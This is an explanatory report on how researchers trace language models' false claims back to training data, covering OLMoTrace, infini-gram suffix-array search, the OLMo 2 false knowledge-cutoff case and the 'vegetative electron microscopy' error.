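# Tracing Language Models' False Claims Back to Their Training Data

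## What it means to trace a false claim to training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. It learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. Language models often make false claims. Tracing a false claim means searching the corpus for text that might account for it. The search may find a page with the same mistake, a correct page that the model garbled, or nothing.

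Here, a false claim is a statement by a model that a named reference source contradicts. Much of the research literature instead uses the broader term "hallucination". *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large test for hallucinations, counts even a true statement in a summary as one if the summarised article does not support it.

### How a model learns from its corpus

Developers first split the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A p close to 1 gives a penalty near 0, while a p of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the program shifts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers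 that determine its predictions) slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true or record which document changed which parameter, so anyone tracing a claim has to infer its source afterward.

Pretraining is usually only the first stage of training. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, plus 34 billion tokens for mid-training and 1.6 billion for post-training.

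Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen selection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the selection for the next generation, which was 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers, worked reasoning and good web pages. The developers label more than half of it synthetic, meaning that other models or programs generated or rewrote it.

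Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring program rewards the good ones. Some of what shapes the model at this last stage was therefore never in any corpus.

More than 99% of OLMo 2's training tokens belong to pretraining, but the number of tokens in a dataset is a poor guide to its effect on the model. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining partly because such data tends to have an outsized influence on test results. Searching only the pretraining text can miss a small file that had a large effect.

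### Open corpora and their substitutes

Searching the web can't replace searching the training corpus. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion crawled web documents, many of them duplicates, and trained on 3.15 billion after filtering, removing duplicates and sampling. A search engine may return a false page that the model never trained on, or miss one it did train on because the page has since disappeared from the web.

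Most developers do not let others inspect their training data. When Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) published *Dolma*, a corpus built for open research, they noted that the makers of GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training text, and that Llama 2 and Mistral were released with their parameters but without their data. This had not changed much by 2026, when Islam and Zaman audited 41 model releases in *What Carries Forward?* (2026). None of the 27 "open-weight" releases, which provide the parameters but little else, met the audit's criterion for replicable data. All 14 fully open releases did, partly because access to the data helped determine which releases were classified as fully open.

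An open corpus is a collection of training text that anyone can download or search. The table lists the main ones and the models trained on them. The sizes up to Dolma come from Soldaini and colleagues, the figure for OLMo 2 from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from the developers' own reports. The sizes are only roughly comparable because programs split text into tokens in different ways.

| Corpus | Tokens | Contents | Models |
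|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 175 billion | Web pages | T5 |
| The Pile | 387 billion | Web pages, books, papers, code | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
| ROOTS | About 400 billion | Many languages; 30% English | BLOOM |
| RedPajama v1 | About 1.2 trillion | Reproduction of the first LLaMA's training data | RedPajama-INCITE |
| Dolma | 3.1 trillion | 81% web pages; code, Reddit posts, papers, books, Wikipedia | OLMo |
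| olmo-mix-1124 | 4.6 trillion | Mostly web pages, with papers and mathematics | OLMo 2 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code | Olmo 3 |
| Apertus 1.0 data | 15 trillion | Text in over 1,000 languages | Apertus 1.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 additions | 4 trillion (8B model), 2 trillion (70B model) | Text, images, audio | Apertus 1.5 |

Three of these rows are from the Allen Institute. It built Dolma because, as *OLMo* (2024) explains, the lack of published data had made it hard to study how training text affects what models can do. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents the successor, whose mid-training data the institute also released. The fourteen fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit also include Amber, K2, MAP-Neo, Marin and Cerebras-GPT.

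Apertus, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, is one of the newest model families. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) provides a list from which anyone can download every dataset used. The training loss skips a random subset of token positions, so the model never learns to complete some of the words in a passage and is less likely to recite text word for word. This makes tracing harder, because a search for identical wording would presumably find fewer matches in the model's output, even where the content came from the corpus.

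Two other recent releases differ in openness. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) releases the data mixtures and intermediate versions of the model for every stage. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, which was trained on open data except for one commercially licensed corpus, Genios. Its developers point out that it meets one current definition of open-source AI but would fail stricter ones that require every training token to be redistributable. An outsider searching the open data would find no source for an error that the model picked up from Genios.

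Nearly all these collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007, so a mistake on a much-copied page can reach many models. Researchers often have to search a proxy corpus, a public corpus used in place of a model's undisclosed training data, and the shared source partly justifies this. Ravichander and colleagues examined errors from eight models, of which only OLMo had public training data. They used C4 as the proxy for the Llama models and OpenWebText, a much smaller web collection, as the proxy for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

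A proxy corpus provides better evidence the more closely it resembles the model's actual training data. The developers of the first LLaMA named their sources and gave the proportions. According to Islam and Zaman, the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent breakdown, so the case for using C4 as a proxy weakens with each generation. Finding a text in a proxy corpus shows that it was in circulation, but failing to find it shows very little, because the text may be in training data that nobody outside the company has seen.

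Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and the strongest commercial systems are closed altogether. Almost everything researchers have established by searching a model's actual training data therefore concerns models below the frontier.

### Three possible origins

Ravichander and colleagues sort false claims by what the corpus contains. Their Type B, which this report calls a repeated error, is a false claim that appears in the corpus or comes from corpus text taken out of context. For instance, two versions of Llama 2 wrote code that loads a Python package called "my_class", which is not in the public index of Python packages. Programmers often use such names in their own code to refer to another file in the same project, and the line is wrong when a model reproduces it without that file.

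A misrecalled fact (Type A) is a false claim that a model makes even though the correct fact is in the corpus. When asked about American senators, models named the wrong universities even when the searched corpus contained a Wikipedia article with the right one.

In a fabrication (Type C), the corpus contains neither the correct fact nor the false one, so the model cannot have copied the error or garbled the correct fact. For example, a model might answer 1923 when asked for the founding year of a village choir that no document mentions.

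These three labels depend on two yes-or-no questions, whether the correct fact is in the corpus and whether the false one is, and both answers can be yes. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. A corpus may include accurate news articles that place his birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya. If a model trained on that corpus answers "Kenya", the answer is both a repeated error and a misrecalled fact. This is probably the usual case for well-known subjects, because popular falsehoods attract corrections, which also end up in the corpus. The shares of the two types therefore need not add up to 100%, and a study that reports only one may not have checked for the other.

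Fabrication is the only label that rules out the other two, and it is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that billions of documents don't contain something. Ravichander and colleagues searched for facts as the models stated them, and acknowledge that a corpus may contain the same facts implicitly. Some apparent fabrications will be errors that the model repeated from training data but the search failed to find.

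### Wording, support and cause

Sorting claims in this way assumes that we can tell when a document "contains" a claim. That involves three separate questions: whether the model's wording occurs in the corpus, whether some document supports the claim, and whether some document caused the model to make it.

Suppose a model writes, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1947," although it opened in 1937. Suppose also that the training corpus contains a page of corrected student mistakes with the line "Wrong: The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1947." This line contains a verbatim match, a run of words in the model's output that occurs identically in the corpus. The page does not support the claim, because its author quotes the sentence to reject it.

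Suppose there is also a travel blog whose author writes that San Francisco's great orange bridge "took its first cars two years after the war". The blog shares no distinctive phrase with the model's sentence, so a search for the model's wording would miss it. It is still a supporting document, which is any document that states or implies the claim, whatever its wording.

It is possible that neither page affected the claim. The model may have produced "1947" because thousands of accurate pages about other bridges, schools and airports contain the words "opened in 1947", and the date was a plausible way to finish the sentence. In that case, the accurate pages would be the influential documents, meaning those whose presence in the training data made the model more likely to produce the claim.

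A short phrase in a model's output may match the training data by chance. Any large corpus contains "opened in 1947", but it also contains "opened in 1946", which the model did not write. A match counts as evidence only when compared with the base rate, which is how often similar strings that the model did not write also appear in the corpus.

A document d influences a claim c if a model trained on corpus D is more likely to produce c than a model trained on D without d, or P(c | D) > P(c | D without d). Reading the document can't establish this. The direct test is to train the model with and without the document, preferably several times each because training involves chance. This is too expensive to do for a single blog post. Ettinger and colleagues report that training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost about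 $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

Even with unlimited compute, removing one page at a time and retraining the model would give misleading results when an error is widespread. If five hundred pages contain the same wrong date, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so none looks influential alone, although together they may be the whole cause. Researchers therefore either estimate influence with mathematical approximations or plant falsehoods in a corpus and observe what the model learns.

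Researchers who build text-search tools are usually careful not to claim causation. Liu and colleagues, whose system finds verbatim matches for OLMo's output, warn users not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of the output or as support for it. Ravichander and colleagues also leave causal tests to future work, so their types describe what a corpus contains without establishing what happened in training.

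### Imitation or guesswork

Researchers have held two rival expectations about what such searches will find. One goes back to TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. On this view, a model learns to reproduce what people write, including their false claims, and a better imitator reproduces those claims more faithfully. Lin and colleagues called such claims "imitative falsehoods", and the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful.

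The other expectation is that models guess where they lack data, because a program built to continue any text will produce a plausible name or date even when the training data didn't contain the right one.

If imitation accounts for most falsehoods, a search of the training corpus should find the false claim more often than the base rate. If most come from guessing, the search should mostly find neither the falsehood nor the truth. Misrecalled facts are hard to explain on either view, because the model wrote something false even though the right answer was in its training text.

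## A false knowledge cutoff date found by searching 4.6 trillion tokens

OLMo 2 13B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), once falsely wrote that its last update was in August 2023. Its knowledge cutoff, the date when its pretraining text ends, was December 2022. The developers looked for the source of the mistake with OLMoTrace, their tool for finding verbatim matches between a model's output and its training data. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* reported the case in April 2025.

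OLMoTrace highlighted the words "of my last update in August 2023, I cannot provide real-time updates or" in the reply and displayed matching examples from the post-training data beside them. Ai2 concluded that the model may have learned the date from these examples, and removed content with knowledge cutoff dates from the post-training data of the larger 32B model.

This looks like an unusually clear case of a model repeating an error from its training data. Web pages from 2022 or earlier could hardly contain an assistant's remark about its August 2023 update, so the date probably didn't come from pretraining. Anyone who had searched only the pretraining text would probably have found nothing and might have concluded that the model made up the date.

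Ai2 did not say who wrote the examples. Developers often train one assistant on another's answers, so these may have come from an assistant whose cutoff date really was August 2023. In that case, the model would have repeated a statement that was true of the other assistant.

Removing the dates could have tested whether they caused the false claim, but Ai2 did not report what cutoff the 32B model gives when asked. Even a changed answer would not isolate the effect of the dates, because the 13B and 32B models also differ in size and in the rest of their post-training data. A cleaner test would repeat the 13B model's post-training without the dates, which would take far less computation than repeating its pretraining. In September 2026, Ai2 reported a later project that went further, in which Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used Ai2's open post-training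 data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

### Looking up a phrase in a sorted corpus

Just reading 4.6 trillion tokens from a disk at one gigabyte per second would take about two and a half hours. OLMoTrace returns results in seconds because its developers built a suffix array in advance, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the words that follow it.

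A small corpus might consist of one sentence, "The bridge opened in May and the tunnel opened in June." A stretch of text can start at any of its eleven words and run to the end of the sentence. Sorting these eleven stretches alphabetically, ignoring capitalization, gives this table.

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the tunnel opened in June |
| 2 | 2 | bridge opened in May and the tunnel opened in June |
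| 3 | 10 | in June |
| 4 | 4 | in May and the tunnel opened in June |
| 5 | 11 | June |
| 6 | 5 | May and the tunnel opened in June |
| 7 | 9 | opened in June |
| 8 | 3 | opened in May and the tunnel opened in June |
| 9 | 1 | the bridge opened in May and the tunnel opened in June |
| 10 | 7 | the tunnel opened in June |
| 11 | 8 | tunnel opened in June |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 2, 10, 4, 11, 5, 9, 3, 1, 7, 8. The index doesn't have to store the right-hand column, because a program can read that text from the corpus.

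To look up "opened in", the program starts at the middle row, row 6, which begins with "May". "Opened" comes after "May" in the alphabet, so the phrase can only be in rows 7 to 11. The middle of those is row 9, which begins with "the", so the phrase must come earlier. That leaves rows 7 and 8, which both begin with "opened in", so the phrase occurs twice, at words 9 and 3. All occurrences of a phrase are in neighbouring rows, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last.

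The same lookup works for a phrase that the corpus doesn't contain. Suppose a model writes "the tunnel opened in May" when it actually opened in June. Alphabetically, this phrase belongs between rows 10 and 11. Row 10 begins with the same four words, "the tunnel opened in", and row 11 shares no opening words. No other row can match more of the phrase than these two, because sorting puts the texts with the most similar beginnings next to each other. So one lookup finds the longest opening part of the phrase that occurs anywhere in the corpus.

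### Scaling the index to a full training corpus

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to corpora of up to three trillion tokens. Its search engine, infini-gram, sorts tokens by their ID numbers instead of alphabetically but otherwise works the same way. It stores each token in two bytes and each suffix array entry in five, for a total of seven bytes per token. At that rate, OLMo 2's training data needs about 32 terabytes, which fits on the OLMoTrace server's 40 terabytes of solid-state disks.

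The older method counted every phrase in advance. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of all five-token phrases would fill 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to look up longer phrases. The suffix array for the same corpus takes about 10 terabytes and can find phrases of any length.

Building the array requires the whole text in working memory, so the developers split a large corpus into shards of up to 500 billion tokens, sort each shard separately and add up the counts. Searching 500 billion rows takes about 39 halvings, since 2 to the power of 39 is roughly 550 billion, and doubling a shard would add only one more. Phrase length also has little effect on lookup time. On the 360 billion tokens of the Pile, an average lookup took 13 milliseconds for a phrase of ten tokens and 14 milliseconds for one of a thousand.

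OLMo 2's training data is split into 12 shards. For each token in a reply, OLMoTrace runs a binary search of about 40 steps in every shard. Each step takes two disk reads, one from the suffix array and one from the text, for a total of about 960 reads per token. The disks can deliver 80,000 reads per second, so Liu and colleagues calculate that tracing a 100-token reply takes about 1.2 seconds.

### How OLMoTrace chooses what to highlight

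A reply of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' tests, contains 105,111 different runs of consecutive tokens. OLMoTrace finds the longest match starting at each token, so it needs 458 searches rather than one for every run.

Many of these matches are parts of longer ones. In "the tunnel opened in May", the longest match from the first word is "the tunnel opened in". OLMoTrace drops the match from the second word, "tunnel opened in", because it lies inside the first. It keeps the match from the third word, "opened in May", because that match extends one word further. The remaining matches are called maximal spans. A span also cannot begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or a line break.

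Most maximal spans are ordinary phrases, so the next step keeps only the most distinctive ones. OLMoTrace calculates each span's unigram probability by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the whole training data. A span of three common words that make up 5%, 2% and 1% of all tokens has a unigram probability of 1 in 100,000. For a span of two rare names, each making up one token in ten million, it is 1 in 100 trillion. Long spans and spans with rare words get the lowest values. OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest probabilities, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, or 23 spans for a 458-token reply.

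The developers had first ranked spans by length alone. Switching to unigram probability raised the average relevance of the top five documents from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3. However, the filter may miss the source of a false claim. A wrong year in a plain phrase such as "opened in 1947" consists of common tokens, so the filter may drop it in favor of a more unusual phrase elsewhere in the reply, even if the corpus contains the error many times.

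For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten passages that contain it. Most spans occur no more than ten times in the training data. If a span occurs more often, OLMoTrace picks ten occurrences at random, so a user who sees ten passages can't tell whether there are more. A document that contains several spans appears only once in the list. OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans in the reply into one highlight.

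Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that search engines use to score how well a document matches a query. The query in this case is the user's question together with the model's whole reply. For each word t in the query, BM25 multiplies the word's rarity by a measure of how often it occurs in document d, and then adds up the results:

score(d) = sum over t of rarity(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length)),

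where f is the number of times that t occurs in d, and k and b are constants, often set near 1.5 and 0.75. In a common version of the formula, the rarity of a word that occurs in n out of N documents is the natural logarithm of (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5). A word in 2 of 200 documents has a rarity of about 4.4, and a word in 50 of them about 1.1.

The fraction keeps repetition from counting too much. In a document of average length, with k at 1.5, a word that occurs once contributes 1 times its rarity. Three occurrences contribute 1.67 times its rarity, ten contribute 2.17, and the contribution never exceeds 2.5. Longer documents score lower for the same number of occurrences, since they contain more words overall.

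OLMoTrace calculates how rare each word is among the retrieved documents only, which makes the ranking fast. It then sorts the scores into three levels of relevance and shows the more relevant documents and highlights in stronger colours. BM25 compares words regardless of their order, so a page that repeats a false claim and a page that refutes it can receive nearly the same score.

### Tests of speed and relevance

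Liu et al. tested the system on 98 conversations their colleagues had with OLMo models. The system took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and retrieve the passages.

They also scored the top-ranked documents for relevance. A document scored 0 if it was about a different topic, 1 if it was too general or gave too little information, 2 if it was on the right topic but in a slightly different context, and 3 if it matched the user's question directly. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attack symptoms would score 0 and a page on the side effects of breast cancer treatment would score 2.

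One human expert scored an early version, giving the first document in each list an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43. The developers then gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was somewhat stricter, with averages of 1.73 and 1.28. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The developers then used GPT-4o's scores to choose their settings. The final version scored 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five.

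No person scored the final version. The developers also seem to have tuned the settings on the same 98 conversations they used for the reported scores, which would inflate the final scores somewhat. Even so, only 55% of the top five documents scored 2 or 3, so nearly half of what a user sees first is off topic or too general. The scores measure only how well a document matches the topic, so a document can score 3 without supporting the claim the user wants to trace. The tests also didn't include a set of false claims with known sources.

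### What a highlight proves

In the example of the bridge and the tunnel, the maximal spans were "the tunnel opened in" and "opened in May". Both come from a true sentence. If both pass the filter, OLMoTrace joins them and highlights the whole false sentence as one passage. Ai2 warns users that sometimes no single document contains a highlighted passage, and different documents may cover different parts of it. A user therefore has to open the documents and check whether any contains the words that make the claim false.

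An error can also come from a training document whose wording the model doesn't reuse, and OLMoTrace then highlights nothing useful.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had a similar experience when he tried the tool on Olmo 3 32B Think in November 2025. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), he describes asking the model for a conference biography of himself. The model falsely wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. One phrase the tool highlighted, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", matched a document about a man named Matt Hall. None of the documents he saw had anything to do with him.

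The false claims may be misrecalled facts rather than fabrications. The training data may describe Hall's career in words that the model didn't repeat, and the filter discards most matches before a user sees them. But the phrase from his biography suggests that the model had learned how conference biographies are usually worded and filled in the name of a company.

Matches are also common in text that nobody copied. When Liu, Min and colleagues evaluated infini-gram, they took passages from a held-out part of the Pile and removed documents that overlapped heavily with those passages from the searched corpus. For each token in the passages, they measured the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the corpus. The median was six tokens. New writing by people thus consists largely of short phrases that someone has already written, so a match of five or six tokens in a model's reply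 is no evidence that the model copied it.

In the same experiment, Llama 2 70B's matches with the Pile tended to be longer than those in human writing when it always chose the most probable next token, and about as long when it chose at random among the more probable tokens. Liu and colleagues take the longer matches as a sign that the model may be reproducing memorised text. OLMo 2's training data is about thirteen times as large as the corpus in this experiment, so chance matches there should be longer. OLMoTrace also selects the most distinctive spans in each reply. Finding the base rate for its highlights would require running it on new human writing, which the developers' tests did not include.

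A distinctive false claim that matches the training data is better evidence of copying than a matching true claim, unless many writers would make the same mistake independently. One of Ai2's examples is a correct calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The whole expression occurs several times in the training data, and Ai2 suggests that the model could easily have memorised it. But a model that had learned to calculate would write the same expression. Teachers who suspect two pupils of copying look for shared mistakes, because correct answers agree anyway.

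Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes. They search for matching words because methods that estimate influence from gradients, which training uses to adjust a model, take too much computation for trillions of tokens. They assume instead that documents sharing wording with the output are likely to have influenced it. That is a reasonable way to find candidates, and the cutoff date shows that it can work, but this example doesn't show how often the candidates are the real causes.

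### Matching breaks where the wording changes

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much small changes of wording affect searches for the source of computer code. The researchers took fragments of 7 to 480 tokens from a public code collection and tested whether search tools could find the originals among 100,000 pieces of code. In the OLMoTrace test, they first altered the fragments to imitate a model that reuses code but renames the variables to suit the user's program. Each longer word that occurred more than twice had a 20% chance of being replaced throughout by a random string.

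The researchers compared OLMoTrace with their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, by mean reciprocal rank. A search earns 1 if the true source is first in the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if it is missing. Each tool's score is the average over all searches, as a percentage. HybridSourceTracker converts each fragment into a list of numbers, retrieves the 100 pieces of code with the most similar lists, and ranks those by the short character sequences they share with the fragment.

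| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace was better only on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed word. In longer fragments, each renamed word interrupts the match, leaving only short spans that appear in a lot of code, so the true source often isn't ranked first. A tool that counts shared pieces loses only the few that contain the new name.

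The gap in the table is probably too large, because Gurioli and colleagues appear to have altered all the fragments for OLMoTrace but only about half of those for their own tool. The renaming was also artificial, since no model wrote the altered code. But OLMoTrace's trouble follows directly from how it works, and it has the same problem with prose. A model that misrecalls a fact may reproduce a correct sentence up to the wrong name or date. The match ends there, just as "the tunnel opened in" ended before "May", and a common phrase alone doesn't identify the document it came from.

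### Which models and corpora people can search

OLMoTrace initially covered the assistants OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMoE, a smaller model from the same institute. Ai2 added Olmo 3 when it released that family in November 2025, and the tool worked on the 32B reasoning model in Willison's test. The core of OLMoTrace is open-source, and the tool can work for any model whose operator has the full training data. A company that keeps its training data secret could therefore use it internally.

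Even an index of the full training data doesn't contain the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Ai2 extended reinforcement learning by 21 days for Olmo 3.1, the December 2025 update of its 32B reasoning model.

Anyone can count a phrase by querying infini-gram directly over the internet. In June 2026, the guide to this service, *API Endpoint*, listed 13 indexes, including the full training data of the three original OLMoTrace models, as well as RedPajama, C4, the Pile and a version of Dolma, but nothing for Olmo 3. The 13B and 32B models have separate indexes, so counting "last update in August 2023" in both is a way to check whether Ai2 removed the cutoff dates. Counting the same phrase with other months would provide a base rate.

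The service can also search for two phrases that occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens. A search for "Golden Gate" near "1947" would find many supporting documents that word the claim differently from the model, but it would miss a blog that gives the date as two years after the war. When a phrase is very common, the service checks only a sample of the documents that contain it, so it can return zero for a pair that does occur together. A zero from such a search is therefore not reliable evidence that a claim is fabricated.

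The size of the indexes limits how much text people can search in this way. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks them with the FM-index, a compressed text index often used in bioinformatics. The FM-index keeps only a fraction of the suffix array, one entry in 32 in this system, and recalculates the others as needed. To do this, it stores the symbol that comes just before each row's text. In the table of the bridge and the tunnel, suppose that the entry for row 7, "opened in June", is missing. The word before it is "tunnel", and the row that begins with "tunnel" is row 11, whose entry is 8, so the missing entry must be 9. The stored symbols also make a separate copy of the text unnecessary, and they compress well because sorting tends to put identical ones side by side.

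For DCLM-baseline, a web corpus of 4.3 trillion tokens, the new index takes 7.5 terabytes, about a quarter of the 30 terabytes that infini-gram needs at seven bytes per token. But the new index is slower to search. Xu and colleagues report that counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds and counting one of a thousand characters takes up to 25 seconds. OLMoTrace makes hundreds of lookups per reply, so it would be much slower on such an index.

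With this method, they indexed 46 terabytes of text, including DCLM-baseline, the Pile and three complete Common Crawl collections from January to March 2025. They estimate that one machine could index all of Common Crawl in about 1,200 days, and that 1,500 machines could do it in 19 hours. The public can access the indexes through infini-gram mini's API endpoint. When a model's training data is undisclosed, the 2025 collections are only a substitute for it, but they are much larger and more recent than C4.

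## "Vegetative electron microscopy", a scanning error that models repeat

In 2025, three researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia traced an error in commercial language models, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", without access to any of the models' training data. Electron microscopes make images with a beam of electrons instead of light, and biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant as a spore. But no method called vegetative electron microscopy exists, so a model makes a false claim if it writes that a laboratory used it.

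*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed passages from old scientific papers with "vegetative electron microscopy", and concluded that the models had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. The evidence that models learned the phrase is much stronger than the evidence about where they learned it, and there is hardly any evidence that models put it into scientific papers.

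### Two mistakes that produced the same phrase

The phrase seems to have arisen twice, by unrelated mistakes. Snoswell and colleagues trace its first appearance to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which someone later scanned and converted to text. In one of them, from 1959, the left column contains the words "the vegetative cell wall", and "electron microscopy" appears in the right column directly opposite "vegetative". If a program converting the scan to text misses the gap between the columns, it reads straight across the page and joins the words on either side.

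The second mistake involves scanning electron microscopy, a common method in which an electron beam sweeps across the surface of a sample. The Farsi word for "scanning" is *robeshi*, and the word for "vegetative" is *royeshi*. In the middle of a word, the Farsi letters for b and y have the same shape, but b has one dot underneath and y has two. One extra dot therefore turns "scanning" into "vegetative", and a translator given the wrong word would write the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues found this phrase in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, and they think a translation error of this kind was the cause.

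### Twenty-two papers and their publishers

A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. According to Retraction Watch, a website that reports on flawed and withdrawn research, he commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for discussing published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates scientific fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found several more papers, most with authors from Iran. By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 papers with the phrase.

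The publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing a compromised peer review process and irrelevant references as well as nonstandard phrases. MDPI, a Swiss-based publisher, corrected another paper by changing the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy".

Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a February 2024 paper about making cellulose from farm waste. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the sample was cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

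### Comparing one generation of models with the next

Magazinov had suggested that an AI model might have picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and repeated it in machine-written text, which others then plagiarised. The QUT team tested the first half of this idea by giving models snippets of the original 1950s papers and checking whether each continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. A model trained only on normal English would probably continue "the vegetative" with a word such as "cell". A model that continues with "electron microscopy" was probably trained on text in which the two columns had run together.

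The team then compared models of different ages. The table gives their results beside what the developers have published about the training data.

| Model | Released | Published training data | Completed the text with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | Wikipedia and books | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, two book collections, Wikipedia | Yes, consistently |
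| GPT-4o | 2024 | Described only in general terms | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Described only in general terms | Yes |

If GPT-3 produces the phrase and the two older models do not, the source is probably training data that only GPT-3 had. The largest such addition is Common Crawl, which supplied about 60% of the text in GPT-3's training mix. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, based partly on an interview with Witzenberger, points out that the team could name Common Crawl only because OpenAI had listed it in its paper on GPT-3. Nobody outside the companies has such a list for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, so the results for those models show only that the phrase persisted.

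Snoswell and colleagues published one measurement, a screenshot of a test on the model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to its caption, the 17 most likely completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy", and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. The phrase should hardly exist in English, so this strong preference is good evidence that the model had learned it.

### How far the evidence supports Common Crawl

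Common Crawl is a plausible source. It is by far the largest known difference between GPT-3's training data and that of the older models, and it covers so much of the web that it is likely to include text from digitised journals. The Mozilla Foundation has described it as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI since GPT-3, which would explain why models from two companies make the same mistake.

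But elimination works only if a model reliably reproduces a phrase that was in its training data, and small models often don't. Larger models can reproduce much more of their training data, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion. GPT-2 may therefore have trained on the phrase without learning it well enough to repeat it. BERT is an even weaker comparison, because it was built to fill in missing words in a passage rather than to continue one.

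It is also unclear which model the team tested as GPT-3. The article names GPT-3, but the screenshot shows a model from the later GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its public service in January 2024, so a test in early 2025 probably used a successor. Witzenberger told Freethink that the change between models showed roughly when the phrase had entered the training data. If the test used a successor, the phrase may have entered the data after 2020, in text that OpenAI did not list in its GPT-3 paper.

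Even if the phrase came from Common Crawl, it may not have come from the 1950s papers, because a crawl from 2019 or later could also contain the Iranian papers. The team took its prompts from the bacteriology papers, which is some evidence for the scan, since a model trained on the phrase only in papers about nanoparticles or wastewater would be less likely to produce it there. But a model could also have combined the two terms itself, because the snippets discuss vegetative cells and electron microscopy close together.

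We can check whether a model learned the phrase from the scanned 1959 paper by looking for other joined lines in its output. A program that reads straight across a two-column page joins almost every line on the left to an unrelated line on the right, so the paper's scanned text should contain dozens of other nonsensical joins. A model that had memorised the merged page should reproduce some of them. If it reproduced only "vegetative electron microscopy", it probably learned the phrase elsewhere. Snoswell and colleagues report nothing about other joined lines.

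They also don't report finding the phrase in Common Crawl, which they explain holds millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large technology companies can process. Retraction Watch noted that the 1959 paper appears in a Google search for the phrase, so Google's copy of the text may well have the columns merged, but this doesn't show whether Common Crawl's copy does.

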